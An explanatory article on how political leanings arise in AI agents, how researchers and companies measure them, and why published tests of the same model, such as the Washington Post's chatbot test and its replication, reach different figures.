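# Political leanings in AI agents and their effect on political understanding

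## What is a political difference between AI agents?

An AI agent is a computer program, built around a language model, that uses tools such as web search or code to pursue a task over several steps. People ask agents to look up candidates, summarise bills, analyse public data and draft letters to officials. Two agents given the same request on a contested question can return answers that favour different sides, rely on different newspapers, or differ only in what they mention first. Researchers usually call these differences political bias or political leaning.

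Two AI agents differ politically if, over many repetitions, one agent's answers consistently lean further towards a side than the other's, and the gap is larger than the ordinary variation between runs of a single agent. One pair of answers is weak evidence of a difference, because the same agent rarely writes the same answer twice. "Leaning" describes how an agent behaves and implies nothing about whether it has convictions.

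### From language model to agent

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). After "The tariffs have raised", a model might give "prices" a high probability, "revenue" a lower one and "giraffes" almost none. Software picks a token, usually partly at random, adds it to the text and runs the function again, repeating these steps to produce whole paragraphs. The randomness is one reason the same starting text can lead to different paragraphs.

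The model's next-token probabilities depend on its weights, which are billions of adjustable numbers. In pretraining, the developer runs the model over an enormous collection of text and adjusts the weights to make each token that came next in the text more probable. The model can pick up political leanings from this text even if nobody writes an opinion into the model. The collection contains more English than Hungarian and more writing by people who publish than by people who don't, and the model's probabilities reflect what those writers tended to put after the word "tariffs".

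Post-training turns this text predictor into an assistant. Developers supply examples of good answers, collect ratings of the model's own answers from people or other models, and adjust the weights towards answers that earn a high rating or reward. The raters' preferences influence the model at this stage, as do the company's written guidelines on when to offer an opinion and which terms count as loaded. Finally, the developer or operator writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user writes anything. The system prompt doesn't change the weights, and an operator can rewrite it quickly, but a line such as "present both sides of political questions" can change many answers.

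The model still only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, makes it an agent. In the cycle that *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) describes, the model writes a request to use a tool, the harness carries it out by running a search or a program or opening a file, and the harness then returns the result to the model as more text for its next decision. The harness may also keep a memory of information about the user from earlier conversations. It can put this information in the system prompt, in a hidden message before the user's question, or in a file that the model opens when needed.

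Two products that share a model can therefore differ politically, and so can two models in the same harness. Different parties also control different components. The developer writes the instructions, publishers write the pages that a search returns, and the user's history fills the memory. Someone who sees only the final answer cannot tell which component caused a political tilt, so Hagar built a testing framework that changes one component at a time while holding the rest fixed.

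### One question, step by step

In the last days before the American midterm elections of November 2026, a research group at Princeton University recruited 160 ChatGPT users and sent a set of political questions through their accounts. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reprints one of them, "How have the tariffs affected the country?" The question leaves open which tariffs, since when, and whom "the country" covers, which could be shoppers, steelworkers, soybean farmers or the Treasury, even though it looks like a plain request for information.

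**The search query.** An agent partly interprets the user's question when it writes a search query, before it has read anything. For a question about tariffs, "tariffs effect on consumer prices" and "tariffs factory jobs and revenue" are both fair readings, but they bring up different pages. If the agent's memory shows that the user runs a small import business, the agent may narrow the query to importers without the user knowing.

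**Agents can differ in which documents they open.** A search might return ten results, and the agent might open three of them. A union's report, a free-market think tank's estimate and a White House fact sheet would each give the answer a different starting point. Hagar points to controlled experiments in which a news publisher's identity influenced how often models cited it, even when several outlets had covered the same story.

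Sometimes an agent's political tilt comes from which sources are available to it. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes how Adam Johnson, a voter in Morgantown, West Virginia, spent hours going through a ballot with ChatGPT. On immigration, the chatbot listed several positions of the sitting senator, Shelley Moore Capito. It had found less detailed material on her challenger, Rachel Fetty Anderson, and wrote that it had avoided assigning her generic Democratic positions without evidence. That choice is defensible, but it left Johnson with much less information about Fetty Anderson's views than about Capito's.

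An agent has to weigh documents that disagree, and it will give some findings more space than others. If it runs code on price data to measure the effect of tariffs, it must also choose a starting month. Starting just before the tariffs took effect can give a different price rise from starting a year earlier, and few users will check which month the program used.

AI agents can differ politically in their wording. "A tax on imports" and "protection for American industry" can describe the same measure. "Prices rose" and "prices rose by less than forecasters had feared" can both be accurate.

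The answer's **conclusion** may be that the tariffs did harm, that they did good, or that it depends on what the reader values. The answer may also give no conclusion.

Each of these steps affects the next. A query about prices leads to pages about prices, and even a fair summary of those pages will be an answer about prices. A researcher who checks only the last paragraph for an opinion can miss the effect of the earlier steps.

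### Stance, slant, error and even-handedness

Suppose that after tariffs took effect, customs revenue rose and steel mills hired, but consumer prices also rose and manufacturers that buy steel cut jobs. One agent reports the revenue and the hiring, and another reports the prices and the job cuts. Neither says anything false or offers an opinion, but their readers would come away with opposite impressions. This is slant, a tilt towards one side in emphasis, framing, sources or omissions. A stance is a position that an agent states, either on its own or because a tester makes it, such as "the tariffs should go". An agent can have either without the other.

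Factual error is different from political leaning. An agent that reports a 2% price rise as 12% makes a mistake that happens to help the tariffs' opponents. If its other mistakes help the tariffs' supporters about as often, the agent is unreliable but has no political leaning.

Even-handedness can be judged only by comparing an agent's responses to opposing requests. For example, a user might ask for one speech defending the tariffs and another attacking them. If one speech is stirring and the other begins with three paragraphs of caveats, the agent has treated the two sides unequally, whatever stance it would give if asked.

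An answer can look balanced without being accurate. For example, American customs officials collect tariffs from the importer, normally a company in the United States, but Donald Trump has often said that foreign countries pay them. An agent that says importers pay contradicts Trump, and some of his supporters will read the answer as partisan. An agent that gives both claims equal space looks balanced but misinforms its reader.

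It is harder to establish who ultimately bears the cost of a tariff. Foreign exporters may cut their prices, importers may accept thinner margins, and shops may pass the cost on, in shares that vary by product and period. A range of estimates is therefore more accurate than the overconfident claim that American consumers pay all of it. Whether balance is appropriate depends on the state of the evidence on the exact question, which people also dispute. Facts can be politically awkward for either side. For example, nuclear power has caused far fewer deaths per unit of electricity than coal, which is unwelcome to anti-nuclear parties, many of them on the left.

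### Left, right and the second axis

The terms "left" and "right" date from the French Revolution, when defenders of the king's powers sat to the right of the National Assembly's presiding officer and their opponents sat to the left. Today the left broadly favours redistribution, public services and change in social customs, while the right broadly favours lower taxes, private enterprise and tradition. A single left-right scale reduces these economic and social views to one number.

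Many researchers use two numbers instead. In *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, a study of what people write to chatbots, Zu (2026) scores each stated opinion on an economic axis and a social one, both running from −2 (strongly left or progressive) to +2 (strongly right or conservative). A person who wants much more redistribution and a return to traditional family roles might score −2 on the economic axis and +2 on the social one. Those scores average to 0, the same as a lifelong moderate's, even though both are extreme. Zu does not score messages that state no position, such as a request to explain an immigration form.

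Either kind of scale needs to specify a country and a year. Tax-funded health care for everyone divides the main American parties, but in Britain the Conservatives support it. Barack Obama opposed same-sex marriage as the Democratic presidential candidate in 2008 and endorsed it in 2012. Party positions on trade have shifted even more. In 1993 most Republicans in the House of Representatives voted for the North American Free Trade Agreement and most Democrats voted against it, so an answer sceptical of free trade would have sounded closer to the Democrats. The same answer sounds closer to the Republicans in 2026, when tariffs are a Republican president's policy.

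Some studies measure which party an answer favours rather than its ideology. The Algorithms+Elections Project had two language models rate each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side). This scale suits a Senate race in Ohio but not an election in Denmark, which has different parties. It also can't distinguish an economically right-wing answer from a socially conservative one.

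### What counts as political understanding

A political difference between agents matters partly because of its effect on readers' political understanding. Political understanding here means knowing the relevant facts, the strongest reasons on each side and where the parties stand, with an appropriate level of confidence in each. For tariffs, this includes knowing roughly which goods they cover and being able to state the protectionist's and the free trader's arguments in words each would accept. It also includes being more confident about who pays the tariff to customs than about who ends up poorer.

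Confidence is easily mistaken for understanding. Rafael Batista, who studies the social and behavioural effects of AI at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that a chatbot may pick out material that reinforces a user's existing leaning: "So you leave more confident, without necessarily learning more about the world." Understanding is also distinct from opinion, since a voter can come to understand their view better without changing it, or can switch sides after a persuasive conversation and understand less than before.

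### How many people use AI for politics, and for what

Surveys from 2026 put American use of AI for election information between 8% and 40%. The low figure comes from the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports that 8% of 5,273 adults said in mid-October that they were using chatbots for information related to the 2026 elections. *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), from the local news site Fingerlakes1.com, breaks down the same survey by age, giving 11% for adults under 50 and 4% for those aged 50 and over. Among people who use chatbots at all, the share was 15%.

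The 40% figure comes from a survey by the National Conference on Citizenship and the Carter Center. The Algorithms+Elections Project describes it as the share of adults who "have used AI for election-related information". That description covers past and present use of any kind of AI, possibly for any election, while Pew asked only about current use of chatbots for one set of elections. But it is the project's summary, not the survey question, so wording may not explain the whole gap. Still, another broad question produced a similar figure. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), an April poll of 1,000 adults, about 56% said they never use chatbots to inform themselves about politics, so up to 44% do so at least occasionally. That group would include someone who once asked a chatbot what a filibuster is.

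The newsletter caucusai, in *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, reports a May survey by the polling firm Change Research in which 15% of voters planned to seek political information from chatbots. This matches Pew's 15% only by coincidence, since Pew's figure is a share of chatbot users and is based on what they say they do rather than what they plan to do.

In Pew's October survey, 40% of the 427 election users, or about 3% of all adults, had sought suggestions about how to choose whom to vote for. This figure is separate from the Carter Center's 40%. Far more of Pew's election users wanted candidates' positions (76%) or a check on something they had heard (71%).

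These questions all cover deliberate use, but many people read AI text without going to a chatbot. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults in February for *Americans and AI 2026*. Asked whether they ever read the AI summaries at the top of search results, 60% said yes. Only 13% said they used chatbots to get news.

Zu studied what people typed to AI systems instead of relying on surveys, which record only what people remember and admit. The data were 4.30 million conversations from three public collections, dating from 2023 to 2025. Two language models labelled the users' messages, and human coders checked a benchmark of 3,000. A message counted as political if it engaged real public power or governing, which includes a complaint to an agency as well as an argument about a president. By that definition, 3.9% of conversations contained politics. The true share is probably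 lower, since the human coders rejected 23% of the benchmark messages that the main model had flagged. The share also varied greatly by collection. It was 3.3% in WildChat, where users of a free ChatGPT service had agreed to release their conversations, and 18.7% in ShareChat, which holds conversations that people chose to publish. None of the collections is a representative sample of AI users.

Most of this political use was practical. Of nearly 249,000 political messages, 64.7% asked for information or explanation, 13.0% for help with writing, and 11.8% for work on a document, such as a summary or translation. Opinion and argument made up 9.4%. Elections and voting made up only 4.8% of the political conversations in WildChat, far behind policy and government services, so a survey that asks about elections would miss most of the political use Zu counted. Events can shift this balance. After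 the Associated Press called the 2024 presidential race for Trump, American users' political conversations contained more opinions and more heated language, while conversations elsewhere did not change comparably.

These proportions affect which political differences people are likely to encounter. Someone who asks an agent to summarize a housing bill or write a letter to a benefits office will seldom see the agent take a stance. If the agent has a political leaning, the leaning will appear in a clause the summary leaves out or an argument the letter makes weakly.

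## How is an AI system's political leaning measured?

Researchers have no standard test for political leaning in AI. They may have a model fill in a political quiz, vote on parliamentary motions or write for opposing sides, or they may show its answers to human judges or count the partisan phrases in its text. Nearly all of these methods test a language model that answers from what it learned in training, so they leave out most of the steps at which an agent can bias an answer, such as writing a search query or choosing which documents to open.

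### Questionnaires

The Political Compass Test is an online quiz from 2001 with 62 statements, each with four possible answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". One statement is that pride in one's country is foolish because nobody chooses where they are born. The answers determine a position on an economic axis and a social axis. From 2023, researchers gave this quiz and similar ones to chatbots, and ChatGPT's answers mostly placed it on the economic left and the socially liberal side.

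Chatbots often discuss both sides or decline to pick an answer, so testers usually use a forced-choice format, which forbids both responses. In *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, Rozado (2025) gave 20 chatbots three quizzes, ten times each. Each prompt contained one statement, placed between neutral phrases that pushed the model to choose. A second model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, then matched the reply to one of the permitted answers. On average, the chatbots scored left of centre on both axes. Six base models, which had gone through pretraining but not post-training, scored near the centre, but they often answered incoherently, and such answers can average out to a central score.

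A quiz produces a simple result, but its authors decide which statements to include and where the centre lies. Quizzes are also short, usually 20 to 65 items, and rewording a statement can change a model's answer. Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* that scales written for people may not be valid for models and can make a refusal look like bias. A model that picks "agree" when forced to choose may also still give a fair account of both sides when a user asks an open question.

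*PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) replaced the single statements with 20 role-play stories, such as one about a city that becomes a sanctuary for immigrants. Over four stages of each story, the model must weigh conflicting loyalties, name what it won't give up and justify what it sacrificed. Other models then scored the replies from −100 (right) to +100 (left). Seven of the eight models leaned left, with averages between 25 and 39, while Grok's average of −8 was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The models also took firmer positions in the stories than when asked a direct question, scoring 4.5 rather than 3.1 on a five-point scale.

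Role-play of this kind captures more than a quiz, but it still measures what a model does when someone pushes it to take a position, which users may seldom do. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) describes an analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week, which found that users asked whom or what to vote for in about 0.01% of American conversations with its model Claude.

### Votes on real motions

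Parliaments produce far more political statements than quiz authors do, and they record how each party voted. For *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026) collected 2,701 motions from the Dutch parliament, with votes from 15 parties; 10,584 from Norway's, with votes from 9; and 2,480 from Spain's, with votes from 10. They kept only the part of each motion that proposes action, because the preamble often contains persuasive language. They gave each model one motion at a time and told it to reply only "for" or "against", though it could also abstain on Spanish motions.

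The researchers compared each model's votes with each party's. They also placed the models on the economic and social axes of the Chapel Hill Expert Survey, in which political scientists rate parties. To do this, they trained a statistical procedure to predict a party's ratings from its votes, then applied it to the models' votes as if each model were a party. For parties not used in training, its predictions accounted for 81–97% of the variation in the experts' ratings.

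In all three countries, the models' votes most closely matched those of left-wing and green parties and least matched those of right-wing parties, such as Geert Wilders's Party for Freedom in the Netherlands and Vox in Spain. On the map, however, the models were close to the Dutch centre-left on economic questions but nearer to the Christian Democrats than to the green and progressive parties on social questions.

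Chen and colleagues also tested whether a party's name changes a model's vote. They put each motion to the model once without a sponsor and then again as a motion from each party in turn, leaving the text unchanged. Coding "for" as 1 and "against" as 0, they computed an Entity Bias Index (EBI) for each party x, which is the average change over all n motions:

EBI(x) = 100% × (1/n) × Σ [R(x, i) − R(none, i)]

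R(x, i) is the model's vote on motion i when the prompt attributes the motion to party x, and R(none, i) is its vote when the prompt names no party. Suppose a model backs 600 of 1,000 motions when the prompt names no party. When the prompt attributes them all to party x, the model switches 80 votes from "for" to "against" and 20 the other way, so it backs 540 and the index is −6%. The index measures only the net change, so a model that switched 50 votes in each direction would score zero.

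Most models backed fewer motions when the prompt attributed them to a right-wing party, and the drop was large for GPT-4o mini in all three countries. The text of the motions stayed the same, so their content can't explain the drop. Some models, however, reacted to almost any party name. Llama 2 backed more motions when they were attributed to parties across the Spanish spectrum, and Mistral 7B backed fewer when they were attributed to nearly every Norwegian party. Comparing a model's scores for different parties is therefore more informative than checking how far one party's score is from zero.

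The large number of motions reduces the influence of any one statement, but the test is still a forced choice and measures only stance. Agreement rates can also mislead, because a model that answers "for" too readily will agree most with the parties that support the most motions, whatever their ideology. The models tested are also old. The best known are GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini, and the rest are small models with downloadable weights. Although the results are good evidence about those systems, they are weak evidence about the agents people use in late 2026.

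### Paired prompts

The AI company Anthropic measures even-handedness instead of stance. Its test, described in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), uses 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 American political topics. Each pair asks for the same kind of work on opposing sides of an issue, such as an essay for a policy and an essay against it. Other tasks include stories, jokes and assessments of evidence.

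A grader model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, reads the answers. Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, the technical documentation, explains how it produces three scores:

- **Even-handedness.** The grader chooses between "response A is better", "response B is better" and "similarly helpful". For an essay, it considers evidence and persuasiveness. A pair passes if the grader gives "similarly helpful" a probability of at least 0.5, and the score is the percentage of pairs that pass.
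- **Opposing perspectives.** The grader rates each response from 1 (a direct, confident argument) to 5 (so hedged that the position is hard to find). The test counts ratings of 4 and 5 as acknowledging the other side.
- **Refusals.** A similar scale runs from full compliance to unhelpful non-compliance. A response with caveats can still count as fully compliant.

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% on even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 Maverick 66%. Anthropic treats the first four as roughly equal. Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views most often (46%), compared with 35% for Sonnet 4.5, 34% for Grok 4 and 31% for Llama 4. Llama 4 refused most often (9%), compared with 5% for Opus 4.1 and 3% for Sonnet 4.5, while Grok 4 almost never refused.

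These figures are hard to compare across products because the Claude models, Grok and Llama ran with their system prompts, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without one. Anthropic notes that a system prompt can appreciably change a model's even-handedness. The main score also doesn't show which side got the better essays, so Llama 4's 66% means only that it often treated the two sides unequally. Two equally poor answers can pass, which is one reason to measure refusals separately. And because the test covers one short request and one response, it can't detect a political leaning that develops over a long conversation.

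Anthropic repeated part of the grading with two other models. On even-handedness, Claude Opus 4.1 agreed with the original grader on 94% of the sampled pairs and OpenAI's GPT-5 agreed on 92%. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed on 85%.

The test is now routine for new Claude models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, a safety report published in September, has a section on political bias and even-handedness. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, also published in September, describes the model as slightly more even-handed than Opus 5. In October, Anthropic reported a score of 99% for Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5.

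*Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), from the machine-run news site The Stochastic Parrot, reports that the pages it checked gave no number of pairs, grader or margin of error for the 99%. The site ran its own 36 pairs with a judge model from outside Anthropic, which rated Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 even-handed on 34 to 36 of them. These results are compatible with Anthropic's figure but can't confirm it, because a model that passes 34 of 36 pairs could have a true rate anywhere from about 82% to 98%, and the site designed its pairs differently from Anthropic's.

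### Ratings by people

Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford University asked the public to judge the partisan slant of AI models' answers. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies, then had Americans compare the answers head to head without naming the models. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 judgements from 10,007 people, or about 18 each.

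Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, reports that on 18 of the 30 questions, raters saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a left-leaning slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw a milder one in the models of seven. This agreement is the study's most persuasive result, since partisan resentment could explain only the Republican ratings. Raters saw the strongest slant in OpenAI's models, four times as strong as in Google's. The average ratings of Google's and DeepSeek's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

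One question asked whether the United States should keep or abolish the death penalty. A model from the Chinese company Alibaba answered that the country should abolish it because human life is always valuable. The answer didn't mention victims' families or deterrence, and raters saw it as left-leaning. When the researchers instructed a Google model to be neutral, it gave strong arguments for both sides and noted that the states remain divided. Raters found such answers less slanted and of higher quality.

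Unlike a quiz, this method can pick up emphasis and omission, and it doesn't depend on a researcher's idea of the centre. But it measures perceived slant. Raters can't notice a fact that both answers leave out, and they may see an accurate statement as partisan if it embarrasses their side. Hall acknowledges that an answer users find neutral may be factually wrong. The researchers reduced this problem by choosing mostly questions about values, so their results are less informative about disputed facts.

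Surveys of this size are also too expensive to repeat for every new model, and the ranking can change between rounds. In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall describes a later round, with models released up to late summer 2025, in which raters judged Grok the most left-wing.

### Comparison with politicians' language

Democrats in Congress talk more about "gun violence" and "voting rights", and Republicans more about "illegal immigrants" and "government spending". Rozado used such phrases to estimate which party a model's writing resembles, a method researchers first developed for newspapers. Rozado took the 1,000 two-word phrases that most distinguished each party's speakers in congressional speeches between 2010 and 2022, after removing terms that are rare outside Congress. Each model wrote 30 policy recommendations on each of 27 topics and 15 short texts about each of 290 public figures.

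Rozado used the Jensen–Shannon divergence to compare how often the phrases appeared in a model's text and in each party's speeches. This measure is zero when two sources use the phrases in identical proportions and grows as the proportions become more different. The model's score is its divergence from the Democrats minus its divergence from the Republicans, so a negative score means its language is closer to the Democrats'.

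Suppose the calculation uses only two phrases, "gun violence" and "illegal immigrants", and "gun violence" makes up 80% of the Democrats' uses of the two and 20% of the Republicans'. If it makes up 60% of a model's uses, the model's divergence is about 0.035 from the Democrats and 0.125 from the Republicans. Subtracting the second number from the first gives a score of −0.09, which is on the Democratic side.

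All 20 chatbots came out closer to the Democrats, and the base models leaned the same way but much less. To check the method, Rozado applied it to a million articles from 48 news outlets. The scores correlated strongly (r = 0.80) with political bias ratings of the outlets from AllSides, a media-rating company.

The check shows that the method can sort newspapers from left to right, but it doesn't establish that a score of zero means neutral. Rozado notes that Democratic phrases such as "health insurance" may simply be more common in everyday English than Republican ones such as "balanced budget". A model that Rozado deliberately trained to be right-wing scored only slightly on the Republican side, which fits that explanation. Counting phrases also ignores what the text asserts. The sentence "Congress should abolish the minimum wage" would move the score to the left because it contains the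 Democratic phrase "minimum wage".

Because every method has such flaws, Rozado averaged this score with three others: the chatbots' quiz results, the political viewpoint of their policy recommendations and how warmly they wrote about public figures. Every chatbot still leaned left in the combined ranking. The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, published the study in January 2025, and newer models have since replaced the ones it tested.

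### OpenAI's five kinds of bias

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five questions, ranging from emotionally charged liberal through neutral to emotionally charged conservative. On immigration, for example, the charged liberal question includes the phrase "racist border militarization", and the charged conservative one includes the claim that the country "is being invaded". The neutral question is about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and economic interests.

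A grader model, GPT-5 Thinking, checks each answer for five kinds of bias:

- **User invalidation:** dismissing the user's viewpoint, for instance by putting the user's words in scare quotes.
- **User escalation:** repeating and amplifying the user's political stance.
- **Personal political expression:** presenting a political opinion as the model's own.
- **Asymmetric coverage:** emphasising one side where several legitimate views exist and the user didn't ask for only one.
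- **Political refusals:** declining a political question without a good reason.

The grader then gives an overall score from 0 to 1, where higher means more biased. The older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and OpenAI reports that the GPT-5 models reduced bias by about 30%. Even the sample answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity didn't score zero. The models did well on neutral and mildly slanted questions and worse on charged ones, especially charged liberal ones. The most common problems were personal opinions, asymmetric coverage and escalation.

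Unlike mirror-image essays, this design tests whether a model's answers shift toward the user's own slant. But the overall score doesn't show the direction of a bias, and the standard of objectivity comes from OpenAI's own guidelines. The test also covers only what ChatGPT writes without web search, which OpenAI said it excluded because search involves separate systems for finding and selecting sources.

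OpenAI also applied the grader to a sample of real ChatGPT use and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all responses showed signs of political bias. Most responses in the sample had nothing to do with politics. Anthropic found that about 5.75% of American conversations with Claude touched on politics, policy or social issues. If a similar share of ChatGPT responses were political, 0.01% of all responses would be about 0.17% of the political ones, or one in 575. That rate is still low, but it depends on how severe a bias had to be for the grader to count it.

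### One pair of requests, three results

Different ways of measuring political leaning can give different results for the same model. Suppose a researcher gives a model two requests: "Write a speech for raising the federal minimum wage to $20" and "Write a speech against raising the federal minimum wage to $20".

For a questionnaire, the tester turns the pair into one statement, "The federal minimum wage should rise to $20", and makes the model choose an answer. In ten runs, the model chooses "agree" eight times and "disagree" twice, so the questionnaire places it on the economic left.

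The paired-prompt test uses both requests as written. One speech describes a cleaner with two jobs and cites studies of states that raised their minimum wage without large job losses. The other describes a café owner who would have to dismiss staff and cites forecasts of job losses at a $20 minimum wage. Both speeches are vivid and four paragraphs long. The grader gives "similarly helpful" a probability of 0.85, so the pair counts as even-handed.

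Human raters would normally read a model's answer to an open question, such as "Should the federal minimum wage rise to $20?" The model replies that it depends on how one weighs higher pay against lost jobs, then spends three sentences on pay and one on jobs. Most Republican raters think the answer leans left, while most Democratic raters see no slant.

All three results can be correct. The questionnaire recorded the model's stance under pressure, the paired prompts tested whether it would help both sides equally well, and the raters reacted to its emphasis. A speechwriter would care most about the second result and an undecided voter about the third. Another model might show the reverse pattern, with a central questionnaire score but a stronger speech for one side than for the other.

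### Can a model grade models?

Anthropic and OpenAI both use a model to judge political bias, and Rozado used models to label viewpoints. A model used as a grader may share the bias it is supposed to detect. If the writer and the grader both learned from similar text to expect thin conservative arguments, the grader may rate a thin conservative essay as a good example of its kind and pass the pair.

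Two studies suggest that models judge political text poorly. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) had models classify news articles by political leaning. The models often labelled neutral articles as left-leaning, and they correctly identified 19.2% of far-left content but only 2.0% of far-right content. In PoliticsBench, Khetan and Khetan gave their three judge models one clearly left-leaning answer, one clearly right-leaning answer and one balanced answer. The judges told the answers apart, with average scores of 50.1, −62.3 and 15.5 respectively, but placed the balanced one left of centre.

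Both studies found that graders rated neutral text as left-leaning. These errors don't fit the simple explanation that a left-leaning grader treats its own position as the centre, because such a grader should rate neutral text as right-leaning. Whatever the cause, the errors matter more when a grader has to place single answers on a left-right scale, which requires an accurate centre, than when it only has to detect a difference in quality between two essays.

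Defenders of AI grading reply that researchers can check graders against people and against each other. Agreement between graders is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because models can share a mistake. Khetan and Khetan chose three graders for their different leanings, yet all three gave the balanced answer nearly the same left-of-centre score.

High agreement rates can also come from easy cases. If two graders each labelled 90% of pairs even-handed at random, they would still agree on 82% of them. Researchers therefore use Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when graders agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. Anthropic reports a kappa of 0.76 between its two Claude graders and 0.55 between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Shared habits could explain why the two models from the same company agree more, but these figures don't prove it.

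Claude and GPT-5, the two graders, disagreed most about Llama 4. According to the appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one response said only that the issue was complex and never did the task. Claude gave such pairs a failing grade, along with pairs in which one side got deeper arguments or better evidence. They applied different standards of even-handedness, and neither standard is obviously politically biased.

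AI grading is therefore more reliable for large differences than for small ones. A somewhat different grader would probably still find a gap between Llama 4's 66% and Gemini's 97%. A difference between 94% and 97% could depend on the choice of grader, because it is smaller than the 8% of pairs on which Claude and GPT-5 disagreed.

Comparison with human graders is a better check, provided that they come from both sides of politics. Human graders are less consistent than models, but researchers can report Republicans' and Democrats' judgements separately, as Westwood, Grimmer and Hall did. Hall has suggested that companies regularly survey small groups of users and train models to predict their ratings, but told Harrison in May 2025 that AI could not yet predict users' perceptions accurately.

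## Why do tests of the same model disagree?

In June 2026 the Washington Post published a test in which 80% of the answers from GPT-5.5, the model behind ChatGPT, contained only left-leaning arguments. An independent replication got much the same result, but the figure fell to 15.8% as the test's conditions were relaxed in stages. Both figures are correct for the conditions under which they were measured. Much of the disagreement between published tests also comes from differences in their conditions.

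### What the Post tested

Washington Post reporter Kevin Schaul used questions that researchers had designed, according to Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias*. Six models answered 30 questions each. A system prompt limited every answer to 30 words at a ninth-grade reading level. It also told the model not to write in the first person, mention the prompt or give "the essay" a title. The Post then sorted the answers by whether they contained only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning arguments or both.

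GPT-5.5 had the highest share of left-only answers. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* gives left-only shares of 70% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 50% for Arya (a chatbot that the right-wing social network Gab markets as conservative), 43% for Claude Opus 4.8, 40% for Grok 4.3 and 7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Among the large American companies' models, only Grok gave many right-only answers, which made up 33% of its total according to Business Today's *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* (2026).

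With 30 questions, each answer is worth 3.3 percentage points. Grok's reported lean to the left rests on 12 left-only answers and 10 right-only ones, and a difference of two answers is too small to show a lean in either direction. GPT-5.5 gave 24 left-only answers and one right-only answer, which is a large enough gap to show a lean to the left.

### Removing the constraints

The replication covered GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Each row below gives the share of answers that contained only left-leaning arguments.

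| Conditions | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| Replication, same conditions | about 80% | 38.0% |
| Without the 30-word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| Without any of the system prompt | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| Without fringe questions either | 15.8% | 0% |

The word limit is the easiest step to understand. Thirty words leave room for a position and perhaps one reason, so a model that would normally go on to give the other side's case has to stop first. Removing the limit cut Claude's left-only share by more than half and GPT-5.5's by about 18 percentage points.

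Dropping the rest of the system prompt had a larger effect on GPT-5.5, even though nothing in that prompt mentions politics. When the replicator tried the sentences separately, the one about the essay's title seemed to matter more than the one about reading level. The word "essay" may lead the model to defend a thesis. But the differences between these versions were within the margin of error, so this is only a guess.

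In the last step, the replicator removed questions on which one of the answers has little support even in its own party. The replicator kept a question only if at least 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans the right-leaning one. One of the Post's questions, for example, was whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territories for resources. The test counted "yes" as the right-leaning answer, although most Republicans would reject it. On the questions that remained, GPT-5.5 gave both sides' arguments 81.1% of the time. All of Claude's remaining left-only answers had been to the excluded questions. The percentages suggest that each model answered every question five times and that 19 of the 30 questions were kept. If so, about two thirds of GPT-5.5's answers to the excluded questions were left-only, compared with about one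 in six of its answers to the rest.

These steps don't measure how much each constraint contributes on its own. Removing the fringe questions first would have changed the set of questions used to measure the word limit's effect, which might then have been larger or smaller. The 30% threshold and the definition of "both" are also choices that could affect the results. Two newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, sorted the replication's answers, and their classifications differed mostly on answers written without the word limit. Claude Fable 5 sometimes classified an answer as two-sided when it mentioned a right-leaning idea but gave it little credence.

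### The lean that remained

An answer can present both sides and still favour one, so the replicator had the two judge models rescore the final set of answers under stricter criteria. This time, 72.6% of GPT-5.5's answers showed at least some preference for the left-leaning side. This is close to the Post's 80%, though the same answers had earlier produced the 15.8% figure. Only 21.1% failed to give right-leaning arguments substantial treatment. For Claude, 29.5% showed some leftward preference, and all of those still gave the right-leaning case serious consideration.

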